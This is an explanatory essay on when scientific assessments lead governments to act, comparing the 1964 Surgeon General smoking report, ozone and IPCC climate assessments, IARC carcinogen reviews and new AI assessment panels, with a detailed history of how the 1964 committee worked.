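# When scientific assessments lead governments to act: smoking, ozone, climate, carcinogens and AI

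## What a scientific assessment is and how its effect can be judged

A scientific assessment is a commissioned review in which an expert panel judges a body of evidence for people who must decide how to act on it. Governments have ordered such reviews on smoking, the ozone layer, climate change and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The strength of the science alone does not explain why major laws and treaties followed some of these reviews and very little followed others.

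In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, the head of the federal Public Health Service, concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. Specialists already knew this. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) counts two earlier statements from the Surgeon General, in 1957 and 1959, and at least two from groups of scientists, all pointing to smoking as a cause. One of those groups wrote in 1957 that the evidence put the matter "beyond a reasonable doubt". The 1964 committee did no new research. It drew on more than 7,000 published articles, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. Yet in 1965 Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets, which it had not done after the earlier statements.

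In climate assessment, by contrast, the findings grew more certain while emissions rose. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, wrote only that humankind was "capable of raising" the world's average surface temperature. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, compares the wording of the panel's summaries. The panel thought it likely in 2001, and very likely in 2007, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 it considered human influence extremely likely to be the dominant cause. In 2021 its *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". Meanwhile fossil emissions of carbon dioxide rose from roughly 25 billion tonnes in 2000 to a projected 38.2 billion in 2026, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). Their growth has slowed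 a good deal, and the 2026 figure is 0.4% below that of 2025.

An assessment's effect cannot be judged only by what happened afterward. Congress might have acted on smoking in 1965 without the committee, so its action does not prove that the smoking report worked. Rising emissions do not prove that the climate reports failed, because emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC.

### What counts as an assessment

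Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to be useful for decisions. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and which body issued it. Publication distinguishes an assessment from a scientist's private advice to a minister. Their definition leaves open whether a panel may do new research. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, is stricter, and its guide for authors allows them to re-analyse existing data but not to undertake new primary research. The UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *Environmental assessment* emphasises the judgement experts use to sort what is widely accepted from what is unknown or disputed.

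That judgement is the main difference between an assessment and a single study. A study reports one set of observations, while a panel has to decide what all the studies show together, including those that don't fit the rest. The 1964 panel on smoking had 24 comparisons of lung cancer patients with other people, and seven studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time, all of which found a link. It also had animal experiments in which tobacco smoke had mostly failed to produce lung tumours.

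An advisory opinion goes further than an assessment and recommends a course of action. The European Union separates the two. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, writes an evidence review, and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers draw on it to write a Scientific Opinion. Campaigners writing a report start from the action they want and gather evidence for it. The Oxford Martin School's *Badgers, bees, beams, floods, and hormones* distinguishes the "science advocate" from the "honest broker" and treats both roles as valuable, so long as scientists are open about which one they are taking.

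In practice, it can be hard to separate assessing evidence from recommending policy. The 1964 committee had no mandate to recommend policy, but it still wrote that smoking warranted "appropriate remedial action", without naming a remedy. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, makes no recommendations on regulation. Yet in the preamble to its reviews, IARC (2019) says that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health".

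### Who commissions, writes, reviews and approves

Procedures differ most in how large a role they give governments, and at the IPCC that role is very large. The IPCC has 195 member governments, which elect its leadership and take its major decisions (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists write the reports unpaid, and thousands more review them. Governments and outside experts comment on the drafts, and the authors must address every comment (IPCC, 2024). Governments then "accept" the full report as a balanced account without going through the text, but they "approve" the summary for policymakers, the short version that gets most of the attention, line by line in consultation with the authors (IPCC, 2024). In 2021 Luxembourg's delegates proposed the word "unequivocal", and those of Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it before the meeting settled on a compromise. The process is slow and often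 bad-tempered, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to dispute later.

Other bodies do not go this far. The parties to the ozone treaty set the scope of the 1994 ozone assessment at a meeting in November 1992 and then left the text to scientists. According to WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), 123 scientists reviewed the second draft by mail, and 80 participants discussed the authors' replies at a final meeting in Switzerland. At IARC, an outside advisory group proposes agents for review about every five years, and the agency's staff choose among them. The staff also pick the experts and screen each for conflicts of interest. The experts meet for about eight days in Lyon. Health officials and observers may attend, but they do not draft text or take part in the evaluation.

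Surgeon General Luther Terry chose the ten members of the committee for the 1964 report from a list of about 150 physicians and scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby, could each strike any name from the list for any reason. The industry therefore had little ground to complain afterwards about who was chosen.

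### The cases

The smoking report of 1964 is the earliest case. Terry announced the review in June 1962 to determine the nature and size of the health hazard. The Royal College of Physicians in London had published its own report on smoking earlier that year.

NASA convened the International Ozone Trends Panel with other American and international bodies to establish whether the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light, had really thinned and whether industrial chemicals were responsible. The panel reported in 1988.

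Three of the cases concern climate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has issued full assessments since 1990. These cover what is happening to the climate, what the consequences are and what people could do about it. The British Treasury commissioned the Stern Review of 2006 to compare the cost of climate change with the cost of preventing it. The review stretches the definition, since one economist, Nicholas Stern, led it with a staff of officials and no panel in the usual sense. Governments requested the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C at the Paris climate conference of 2015. They wanted to know what warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels would do and what holding it there would take.

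IARC's governing council launched the agency's series of classifications in 1971, after many requests for lists of carcinogens. Experts assess whether each chemical, occupation or other exposure can cause cancer in humans.

The assessments of AI are the newest. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in 2023, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do and what dangers they bring. A separate United Nations panel of forty experts first met in March 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), the panel is to report every year on the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI, and is more independent of governments than the IPCC.

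### Hazard and risk

These panels answer different kinds of questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how large that harm is at the exposures people actually have. IARC's experts judge only hazard, so they name an agent as a cancer hazard even if the risk looks low in some settings. In 2019 the agency changed the title of its series from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards", to match what the experts had been doing.

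The 1964 committee identified a hazard when it found that smoking causes lung cancer, and described the risk when it estimated that an average smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop the disease. The distinction matters for judging an assessment's effect because two regulators can accept the same hazard finding but reach opposite decisions if they face different levels of exposure. A regulator's inaction is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone ignored the assessment.

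### Four questions about cause

Clark and colleagues began by treating influence as the power of an assessment to make governments and others act differently "than they would have otherwise". The world that would have existed without the report is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Four questions help to get closer to it:

1. Did the action come after the report?
2. Do the people who acted name the report in records made at the time?
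3. What else was pushing the same way?
4. What would probably have happened without it?

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, and they can rule out an assessment as the cause of a decision. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings in 1988, so they cannot explain the original treaty, though they may help to explain the stricter London Amendment of 1990. Officials often see drafts or sit in on the work, so the relevant date is when the findings reached the people who acted, not when they were published.

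The fact that a review came before a law is much weaker evidence that it had an effect. Governments tend to commission reviews once an issue is pressing, so the same pressure may lead to both the review and the later law. A review can also be a way to put off a decision, which is how public health activists saw Terry's committee when he announced it.

Records made at the time are better evidence of an assessment's effect than credit given afterwards. A committee of the US National Research Council, in the National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, judged that the Ozone Trends Panel "exerted a decisive influence over the policy debate". Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues, in *A road map for global environmental assessments*, hold that the IPCC's reports informed and catalysed support for the Paris Agreement of 2015. One of those colleagues, Robert Watson,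 is a former chair of the IPCC. Both judgements may well be right, but they were made after the outcome was known, and people who produce assessments have reasons to think that assessments matter. Citations from the time can also mislead, since a minister can quote a report to defend a decision already taken.

An assessment is rarely the only pressure on a government to act. By the time Terry's committee first met, four national health organisations had written to President Kennedy asking for a commission, and the London report had helped prompt the administration to respond, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Any estimate of what would have happened without the 1964 report has to assume that these other pressures still existed. The answer is seldom a plain yes or no, because without the report the same law might have passed five years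 later, or a weaker law might have passed at the same time.

### Four outcomes

The National Research Council committee also warned against any single measure of success, and asked of each assessment, "Effective according to whom?" It is useful to distinguish four outcomes. An assessment may put an issue on the agenda, so that people with the power to act start spending time on it. It may change what officials or the public believe. It may contribute to a law, a treaty or a company's decision to stop making a product. Finally, the harm itself may decrease, with fewer cancers, less ozone loss or lower emissions.

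An assessment can be followed by one outcome, such as a new law, without the next, such as a change in behavior. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, and the warning law came in between. Yet cigarette sales set new records in 1965 and 1966, according to American Heritage magazine. In 1966, the 1964 report would have looked like a success judged by law but a failure judged by sales. It was too early to judge the report by deaths, because lung cancer takes decades to develop.

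### What each kind of evidence can show

Insider records, such as minutes, letters and memoirs, are the best source for what people knew and intended. Berridge's *Medicine and the Public* uses the minutes of the Royal College's committee to show that its members decided in March 1960 to give their report a wider circulation than usual. But such records are often incomplete. Parascandola and colleagues found no formal minutes of the 1964 committee in the National Archives and describe the surviving accounts as largely anecdotal. Interviews also have limits. *Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) draws on the perceptions of people who took part in two assessments. Participants notice conversations that were never written down, but they are poorly placed to say what would have happened if they had not taken part.

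Before-and-after data show the size and timing of a change without relying on anyone's memory, but they cannot identify its cause. Cigarette consumption in the United States fell by 6% in 1954, ten years before Terry's report, and then recovered, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. If an official assessment had come out that spring, people would have credited it with the fall. Slow effects are also easy to miss. The dips that CSIRO marks on the curve of global fossil emissions coincide with oil crises, the end of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and the pandemic, and none coincides with an IPCC report. But a report that slightly reduced emissions growth every year would not produce a dip.

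Comparing governments helps in judging an assessment's effect. If several governments receive the same assessment and only some of them act, the assessment alone cannot explain the action, so researchers look for what differed between them. One study in Clark and colleagues' book examines why global climate and biodiversity assessments had so much less influence in India than in richer countries. But countries differ in many ways at once, and there are too few of them to separate the causes cleanly. The choice of cases can also mislead, because historians study the famous assessments, and an assessment is often famous because something happened afterwards. The National Research Council alone produces more than 200 assessments a year, according to *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019), an account by the radio station CAI, and hardly anyone outside the relevant field hears of most of them.

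Randomised experiments come closest to observing the counterfactual. A researcher shows a consensus message, which states what share of scientists accept a finding, to a randomly chosen group of people and uses the rest to estimate what would have happened without it. These experiments usually measure only what individuals say they believe shortly after reading a sentence or two. Researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to receive an assessment, and a shift in survey answers may never lead to a change in the law.

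## Theories of when an assessment leads to action

Scholars disagree about what keeps a government from acting on a scientific assessment. Its ministers may lack the facts, or they may lack advisers they trust. They may also accept all the facts and still disagree with their opponents about what matters. Records or comparisons could contradict each theory's predictions.

### The linear model

In the linear model, science settles the facts and policy follows from them. On this view, uncertainty holds governments back, and an assessment leads to action by reducing it. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, found this assumption on both sides of the quarrel over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, Bjørn Lomborg's book about the state of the planet. Lomborg wrote that statistics had made him an optimist and his critics that their research had left them worried,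 but both thought the facts should decide what to do. The model is still in use. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, objects to a manual for American judges that presents scientific consensus as the motive for action on ozone.

If the model is right, governments will act once scientists agree, and act more firmly as certainty grows, but its record is poor. Grundmann (2006), in *Ozone and climate*, points out that governments agreed to ambitious ozone rules when the science was uncertain, but to much more modest climate rules despite a broad scientific consensus. Congress passed the main American environmental laws in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when, as Sarewitz notes, scientists knew far less about the environment than they did in 2004. By 2004, almost all of those laws were under political attack.

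Defenders of the model can reply that it holds for some problems. Grundmann (2018) accepts in *Ozone and climate governance* that it can describe engineering solutions with a technical core. Without research, nobody would have known that the ozone layer was at risk. Facts may therefore be necessary for action even where they are not enough, but we cannot predict from this weaker claim which reports will lead to action.

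### When a report changes a decision

A simple calculation helps here. Suppose that a government acts if the probability of harm, *p*, times the loss, *L*, exceeds the cost of acting, *C*:

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose action would entirely prevent a loss of 100. If an assessment raises the government's estimate of the probability of that loss from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected loss without action rises from 30 to 60.

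| Cost of acting | Probability needed | Before the report (0.3) | After the report (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | acts | acts |
| 40 | 0.4 | waits | acts |
| 80 | 0.8 | waits | waits |

If acting costs 20, the government would have acted without the report. If it costs 40, the report changes the decision. If it costs 80, the government may believe the whole report and still wait. A report is therefore decisive only when the cost of acting, divided by the loss from the harm, lies between the probability the government assigns to the harm before the report and the probability it assigns afterward.

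The same report can therefore be decisive in one country and change nothing in another, even if both accept it. Greater certainty may also have little effect. The IPCC first called a human cause of warming "very likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 90%, and later "extremely likely", which it defines as at least 95%. If governments treated those figures as the probability of harm, only a government whose threshold for acting lay between them had a reason to change course.

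An assessment that changes no decision may still affect a later one. If a report raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a government facing a cost of 40 still won't act, but the next report may push the probability past the threshold only because the earlier one had already raised it. The statements on smoking that preceded the 1964 report could have worked this way. News about costs can matter as much as news about harm. If a cheap substitute, such as those DuPont developed for ozone-destroying chemicals, lowers the cost from 80 to 40, a probability of 0.6 becomes enough to justify action. If action would prevent only half the loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles.

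The calculation assumes that the government believes the report, that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss, and that the government decides alone. Each of these assumptions is often false.

### Experts with access to government

Ministers rarely read the evidence themselves, so a good deal depends on who explains it to them. In his *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) called these people an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Leaders turn to such experts when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis. The experts explain the likely results of each option and rule some out. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats and keep shaping policy after the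 crisis has passed. On this account, the text of an assessment may matter less than the people who bring it into government.

Haas applied the theory to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), for which he conducted more than 35 interviews, he argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials affected the timing and strictness of controls, mainly by influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer.

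Haas proposed testing the theory by comparing countries where the network is active with similar countries where it is not. If the theory is right, the countries with an active network should act earlier. He also expected members to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes. If they kept pressing for the same policy anyway, the network would be an ordinary interest group.

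One serious objection is that leaders choose their advisers, so a government that already wants to act can appoint experts who favour action. The experts' presence then doesn't explain why the government acted. Haas grants that officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, but replies that these experts may still move policy toward goals the officials did not have in mind. Comparing countries only partly solves the problem, since the governments that give the network access may be the ones already willing to act. Cases in which the experts held their posts before the government took a view would provide better evidence.

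Experts also disagree with one another. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011) describes how experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence on livestock growth hormones differently, and how governments used those interpretations to justify opposite policies. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's article, but few that establish that the experts they study hold the shared beliefs in his definition. Most use "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give advice. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) adds that most of the research looks only at scientists and at single cases, which cannot provide the comparison Haas wanted.

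### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Other researchers looked at how users judge the information. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that information needs three qualities at once to lead to action. It is credible if users find it scientifically sound, salient if it bears on a decision they face, and legitimate if they think the people who produced it were fair and considered users' concerns. Cash and others restated the claim in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson applied it to global assessments in a book they edited in 2006.

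Each quality depends on the audience, and a report that falls short on one should fail with that audience however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. According to Cash and colleagues, the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC took great care over credibility, but participants from developing countries began to question its legitimacy because so few of its scientists came from those countries.

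Panels find it hard to achieve all three because measures that raise one can lower another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the findings. Keeping scientists away from officials protects credibility but reduces salience. Excluding sceptics to protect a panel's scientific standing may make it look unfair, but including everyone may lead it to answer questions that some of its users never asked. Some measures can improve all three. For example, adding scientists from poor countries to a panel from rich ones can bring in missing knowledge and better questions, and also make the panel fairer.

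The theory's weak point is that Cash and colleagues do not say how much of each quality is enough, only that thresholds exist and vary from issue to issue. After any failure, a researcher who looks for a quality that fell short will therefore probably find one. Researchers can meet this objection by asking users to judge these qualities before anyone knows whether the users will act, or by comparing similar places.

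Cash and colleagues make such a comparison in the American Great Plains, where farmers draw on a shrinking aquifer. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model, such as what a limit on pumping would do, and government scientists had their work peer-reviewed. Several Texas districts had no such links with scientists. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked information that would convince local people. The contrast supports the theory, although it concerns local water rather than treaties, and the districts may have differed in other ways. Even then, a government with a cost of 80 can find a report sound, relevant and fair, and still wait.

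### Science and political order made together

In the theories so far, the evidence is finished before politics begins. Karen Litfin's book on ozone instead explains the Montreal negotiations by the power of competing bodies of knowledge, according to the review *Science backs the politically correct* on India Environment Portal. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, goes further and argues that a society uses the same process, which she calls co-production, to settle what counts as knowledge and who has the authority to decide.

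Jasanoff's *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987) describes how American agencies write rules on health and the environment. The process exposes the weak points in scientific claims, and the agency must then put together a plausible scientific rationale for its decision to be legitimate. Scientists, officials and interest groups argue about where science ends and policy begins because the answer determines which of them gets to settle a question. An assessment should therefore lead to action where a country's institutions accept both the people who wrote it and the kind of evidence it uses. Regulators with different legal traditions should draw different conclusions from the same studies, even when exposures and costs are alike. If they regularly reached the same conclusions, that would count against the theory.

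Critics object that this turns everything into politics and denies that environmental problems are real. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in a *Comment* on Sarewitz's article, reply that the critics confuse a claim about how people come to know things with a claim about what exists. CFCs destroy ozone whatever a regulator accepts, but people still have to decide how much proof justifies a ban. Lövbrand and Öberg admit that some scholars take the extreme position. If science and politics shape each other throughout, it is also hard in practice to say what would have happened without a particular report.

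### When more research prolongs a dispute

Sarewitz thinks part of the trouble is that research on a complex problem produces so many real facts that each side can put together a sound case for the policy it already wanted. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Scientists' training also affects how they read the evidence. When oceanographers planned to measure the warming of the sea by sending sound through it over long distances, biologists feared for the whales. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their opposition.

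The earlier calculation shows why evidence may not end such a dispute. Suppose both sides accept a probability of 0.6 and a cost of 40, but one puts the loss at 100 and the other at 30. The first side wants to act. The second would not act even if the harm were certain, so evidence of a higher probability would not change its position.

Sarewitz also makes the testable prediction that, as the stakes rise, more disciplines and institutions will examine a question and uncertainty will grow. His best example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned US storage site for nuclear waste. For more than a decade, government-sponsored research suggested that water seeped through the rock at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Outside reviewers pushed for a tunnel, and samples from it suggested much faster flow. Seven outside experts then gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. President Bush still signed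 a resolution in 2002 that let the project move forward, which Sarewitz attributes to the Republican Party's control of national politics. The case fits the prediction, but the wider range may also have corrected a mistake, and correcting mistakes is a good reason to do research even if it prolongs a dispute.

Climate science fits Sarewitz's theory less well. He noted that the IPCC's range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 1.5 to 4.5°C, had not changed in more than two decades. In 2021 the panel narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, and by then it was much surer that humans were the cause, even though the stakes had not fallen. Sarewitz would answer that agreement on warming settles little, because the dispute moves on to extreme weather, costs and remedies. The politics gives him some support. According to Slate's *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), the American dispute was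 more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research, though the bitterness could have grown without that research.

As a remedy, Sarewitz suggested a "quiet period" in which politicians would argue openly about values before turning back to the science. Lövbrand and Öberg object that this restores the strict separation of facts and values that he had just attacked. But his proposal is milder than that, because scientists could still speak during the quiet period if they declared their values and interests.

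### Why it matters that a report is public

So far each government has decided alone. In international policy, as Haas stresses, its success often depends on what other governments choose. Take two countries that both make a harmful chemical. If only one bans it, factories in the other take over the sales and the harm stays the same. Keep the loss at 100 and the cost at 40 for each country, with a probability of harm of 0.6. If both countries ban the chemical, each avoids an expected loss of 60 at a cost of 40 and so gains 20. A country that bans it alone pays 40 for nothing. If *q* is the probability that the other country will act, a ban is worthwhile only when

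*q* × 60 > 40, that is, when *q* is above two-thirds.

Now suppose each government learns the figure of 0.6 from its own scientists in a confidential briefing, and neither knows what the other has heard. If the first government thinks there is an even chance that the second still believes 0.3, it must think the second is at least as likely to do nothing as to act, because at 0.3 a ban is never worth 40. Its *q* is then at most one-half, so it waits. The second reasons in the same way, so neither acts, even though both know all they need to know about the chemical. They may still not act if each secretly finds out that the other has been briefed, because neither can tell whether the other knows about its own briefing.

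A public report removes these doubts. Both governments read it, each knows that the other has read it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Each government can now expect more of the other, and *q* can rise above two-thirds, even though neither has learned anything new about the chemical. Line-by-line approval at the IPCC may strengthen the effect, since every delegation watches the others accept the wording. Cash and colleagues note a related effect, that people more readily find information credible when others already do.

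Publishing an assessment makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other not to act, neither will, even after the report is published. Changing those expectations may require a treaty conference or a large country that acts first.

For many problems, the obstacle is instead that each country does better by leaving the work to others. Suppose that a ban costs the country imposing it 40 and saves each of two countries 30. Each country loses 10 by imposing its own ban, whatever the other does, although each would gain 20 if both acted. Common knowledge of the harm does not change these incentives. The governments would need penalties or payments that make staying out of an agreement more expensive than joining it.

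If the argument about publication is right, governments and companies whose gains depend on what others do should tend to act together soon after a report comes out, even if they already knew the findings, for example because their officials saw the drafts. Those whose gains do not depend on anyone else should act when they first learn the facts, even if the facts are unpublished.

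## Insider accounts and legal records: the 1964 smoking report

No federal rule followed Surgeon General Leroy Burney's 1959 statement that smoking was the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. But within six months of the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, ordered health warnings on cigarettes. The linear model cannot easily explain the difference, because the main finding had hardly changed. Insider accounts of how the report was produced help explain it, as does comparing the text of the later rules and laws with what the committee wrote.

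LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber (2024), in *Clearing the Air*, give the fullest inside account. Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber sat on the committee. Donald Shopland joined its staff at eighteen as a library technician, and two senior staff members, Peter Hamill and Eugene Guthrie, also contributed. They started the book about forty years after the events, and they plainly admire the report and the people who wrote it. They also searched the National Archives and reproduced documents that contradict their own memories, so readers can check parts of the story.

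### How the committee came about

In June 1961, four health charities and professional bodies wrote to President Kennedy asking for a commission to recommend ways to protect the public from smoking. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which oversaw the Public Health Service, drafted a refusal for him to sign, saying that he was trying to reduce the number of commissions. The American Cancer Society then decided to publish the correspondence if the request made no further progress, and Surgeon General Luther Terry met the four groups in January 1962.

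Terry proposed a study to the department in February and again in April. The second proposal listed seven new developments, including the London physicians' report, limits on tobacco advertising in Italy, Britain and Denmark, and an FTC request for technical guidance on labelling and advertising. Neither proposal got an answer. On 23 May a reporter, L. Edgar Prina, asked Kennedy at a press conference whether he accepted the findings on smoking and what the government should do. Kennedy called the matter "sensitive enough", noted that the stock market was already in difficulty, and promised a reply the following week. Terry announced the study on 7 June.

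LeMaistre and colleagues think that without Prina's question the study would probably not have begun in 1962, "if at all". The dates support the claim about 1962, but the suggestion that the study might never have begun is harder to accept, since the charities, the FTC, Terry himself and Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon were all still pressing for action.

Terry divided the work into two phases. In the first, the committee would establish the nature and size of the hazard. The second would produce recommendations for remedies, and he put off deciding who would carry it out until the first was complete.

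In July 1962 the charities, medical associations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry drew up a list of 155 candidates and removed five. According to Hamill, then a 36-year-old epidemiologist, the industry's representatives never used their veto. He then chose the ten members, subject to approval by Terry and Kennedy. He wanted people who would argue outside their own fields, and he deliberately included two suggested by the industry's research body.

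Before the committee had met, Terry dismissed its executive director, Herman Kraybill of the National Cancer Institute, for breaking the rule against public positions on smoking. Kraybill had told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard", and the industry's public relations firm had circulated the interview. Nobody replaced him, so Hamill did Kraybill's job as well as his own until his health failed in the summer of 1963.

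David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School complained that the selection had become "a popularity contest". He argued that the rule shut out the best scientists, because almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand. Michael Shimkin of the National Cancer Institute joked about a "Flat Earth Committee" that would weigh the evidence for both shapes and conclude that the earth was round after all. Their concerns about expertise and time were reasonable. In Cash and colleagues' terms, Terry gave up some specialist knowledge to gain legitimacy. He drew on more than 150 outside consultants to make up for the lost knowledge.

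### The clash of May 1963

The committee met nine times between November 1962 and December 1963, mostly at weekends and three floors underground in the National Library of Medicine. The Public Health Service had hoped to save time by relying on a book, part-funded by the tobacco industry, that summarised more than 6,000 older articles. Most of the consultants who checked the book thought its conclusions were biased, so the committee reviewed the older studies too. The service also asked tobacco companies for their research. Consultants to one company, Liggett and Myers, submitted nine volumes, but the committee found little new in them.

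Terry had told the press to expect a report in about six months, but he repeatedly promised the committee that nobody would impose a deadline. On 4 May 1963 James Hundley, the assistant surgeon general who usually chaired the meetings, told the members that they had to finish quickly. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, he said they could either sign a report at once or let the Public Health Service write one for their approval. The members sent him out of the room. When he came back, they told him that they would write every word themselves or resign that day and call a press conference, and he gave way.

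Hundley's own minutes, found in the archives, describe a much calmer day. Hundley suggests the private session himself, the members decide to draft their own report, and everyone considers the end of the year a feasible target. The minutes mention neither the two options nor any threat. But Hundley was writing for his superior and had good reason to leave out a quarrel.

Stanhope Bayne-Jones, who spoke for the committee that day, gave an interview in 1966, when the events were still fresh. He remembered that Hundley was worried about slow progress and that the committee had made "a declaration of independence". He also recalled Hundley saying that the staff would write the report if the members could not, which supports the book's account of one of the two options. The evidence for the threat to resign is weaker, because it depends on the memories of LeMaistre and Farber, and the book puts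 Hamill in the room for the ultimatum in one passage and outside it in another. Another member, Leonard Schuman, wrote in 1981 that the government had "completely respected" the committee's independence.

It is also unclear who wanted the report sooner. Hamill said in interviews in 1969 and 1970 that Hundley had told him of pressure from the White House. His co-authors looked for evidence that Terry was involved and found none beyond Hamill's word. Kennedy told reporters later in May that he expected the report "very soon", but the department then told him it would take until the end of the year. The committee heard no more about an earlier date. Meanwhile, Hamill had been asking members about extending the study by some eighteen months, which would have taken it into the next presidential election. If Hundley had heard of this, he had his own reasons to want the report sooner.

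All the accounts agree that the outcome was for the members to write the report and aim to finish by December, the target they had accepted in March. A report issued in May would have been much weaker, because the committee had not yet settled its rules for judging causes or finished its joint analysis of the studies that followed smokers over time, and its chapter on cancer was in poor shape.

### From association to cause

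The tobacco industry typically replied that the evidence was merely statistical. The companies compared it with Koch's postulates, the nineteenth-century rules for proving that a germ causes a disease. Those rules require the germ to be present in every case and to reproduce the disease when introduced into a healthy host. Smoking fails both tests, because some non-smokers get lung cancer and many smokers never do. Almost any cause of a chronic disease would also fail them.

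In June 1963 Hamill took Schuman and two outside experts to Saratoga Springs, New York, for three days to work out a better test. On the last evening one of the experts, Reuel Stallones, wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper of a cigarette packet, and the others added a fifth, that the cause must come before the effect. The full committee debated and adopted all five. The criteria follow, with the evidence on lung cancer.

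| Criterion | Question | Evidence on lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different investigators find the association in different circumstances? | All the comparisons of patients with other people, and all seven follow-up studies, found it |
| Strength | How much higher is the risk among people who are exposed? | Nine to ten times higher for average smokers, at least twenty times for heavy smokers |
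| Specificity | Is the exposure tied to this disease in particular? | The ratio was far higher than for deaths from all causes, which were 70% more frequent among smokers |
| Temporal relationship | Does the exposure come first? | The follow-up studies recorded smoking habits before the deaths occurred |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit what else is known about the disease? | Risk rose with years of smoking and fell after people stopped |

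The risk figures are from the report, as given by the National Library of Medicine. If smoking causes all of a tenfold difference in risk, nine of every ten lung cancers among average smokers would not have occurred without it.

The main rival explanation was heredity. The statistician Ronald Fisher had proposed an inherited factor in lung cancer, and if the same factor also made people more likely to smoke, smoking and cancer would go together without one causing the other. Nobody had found such a factor, and the strength of the association counts heavily against this explanation. If smoking were harmless and an inherited trait caused all the extra cancers, the trait would have to be at least ten times as common among average smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers carried it, at least half of average smokers would have to carry it, and so would every heavy smoker, to account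 for a twentyfold risk.

The committee still nearly split over heredity. Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, gave it a large role in his draft of the cancer chapter. Schuman, the committee's only epidemiologist, spent his vacation rewriting much of the chapter and told colleagues he would resign if Burdette's view prevailed. The other members sided with Schuman, and Burdette almost resigned.

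Evidence from human tissue helped meet the test of coherence. The pathologist Oscar Auerbach had examined the airways of smokers and non-smokers, many of them at autopsy. He found more abnormal cells in people who had smoked more, and no precancerous patches in non-smokers. The animal evidence was weaker. Tobacco tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, but a specialist from the National Cancer Institute warned the committee that such tests alone could not show that tar caused cancer in human lungs.

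Specificity was the weakest of the five criteria, since the report also named smoking as the most important cause of another disease, chronic bronchitis. The criteria therefore could not work as an automatic checklist. The committee wrote that the "causal significance of an association is a matter of judgment", as quoted in the medical journal AJMC's anniversary article, *Surgeon General's 'Smoking and Health' Turns 50* (2013).

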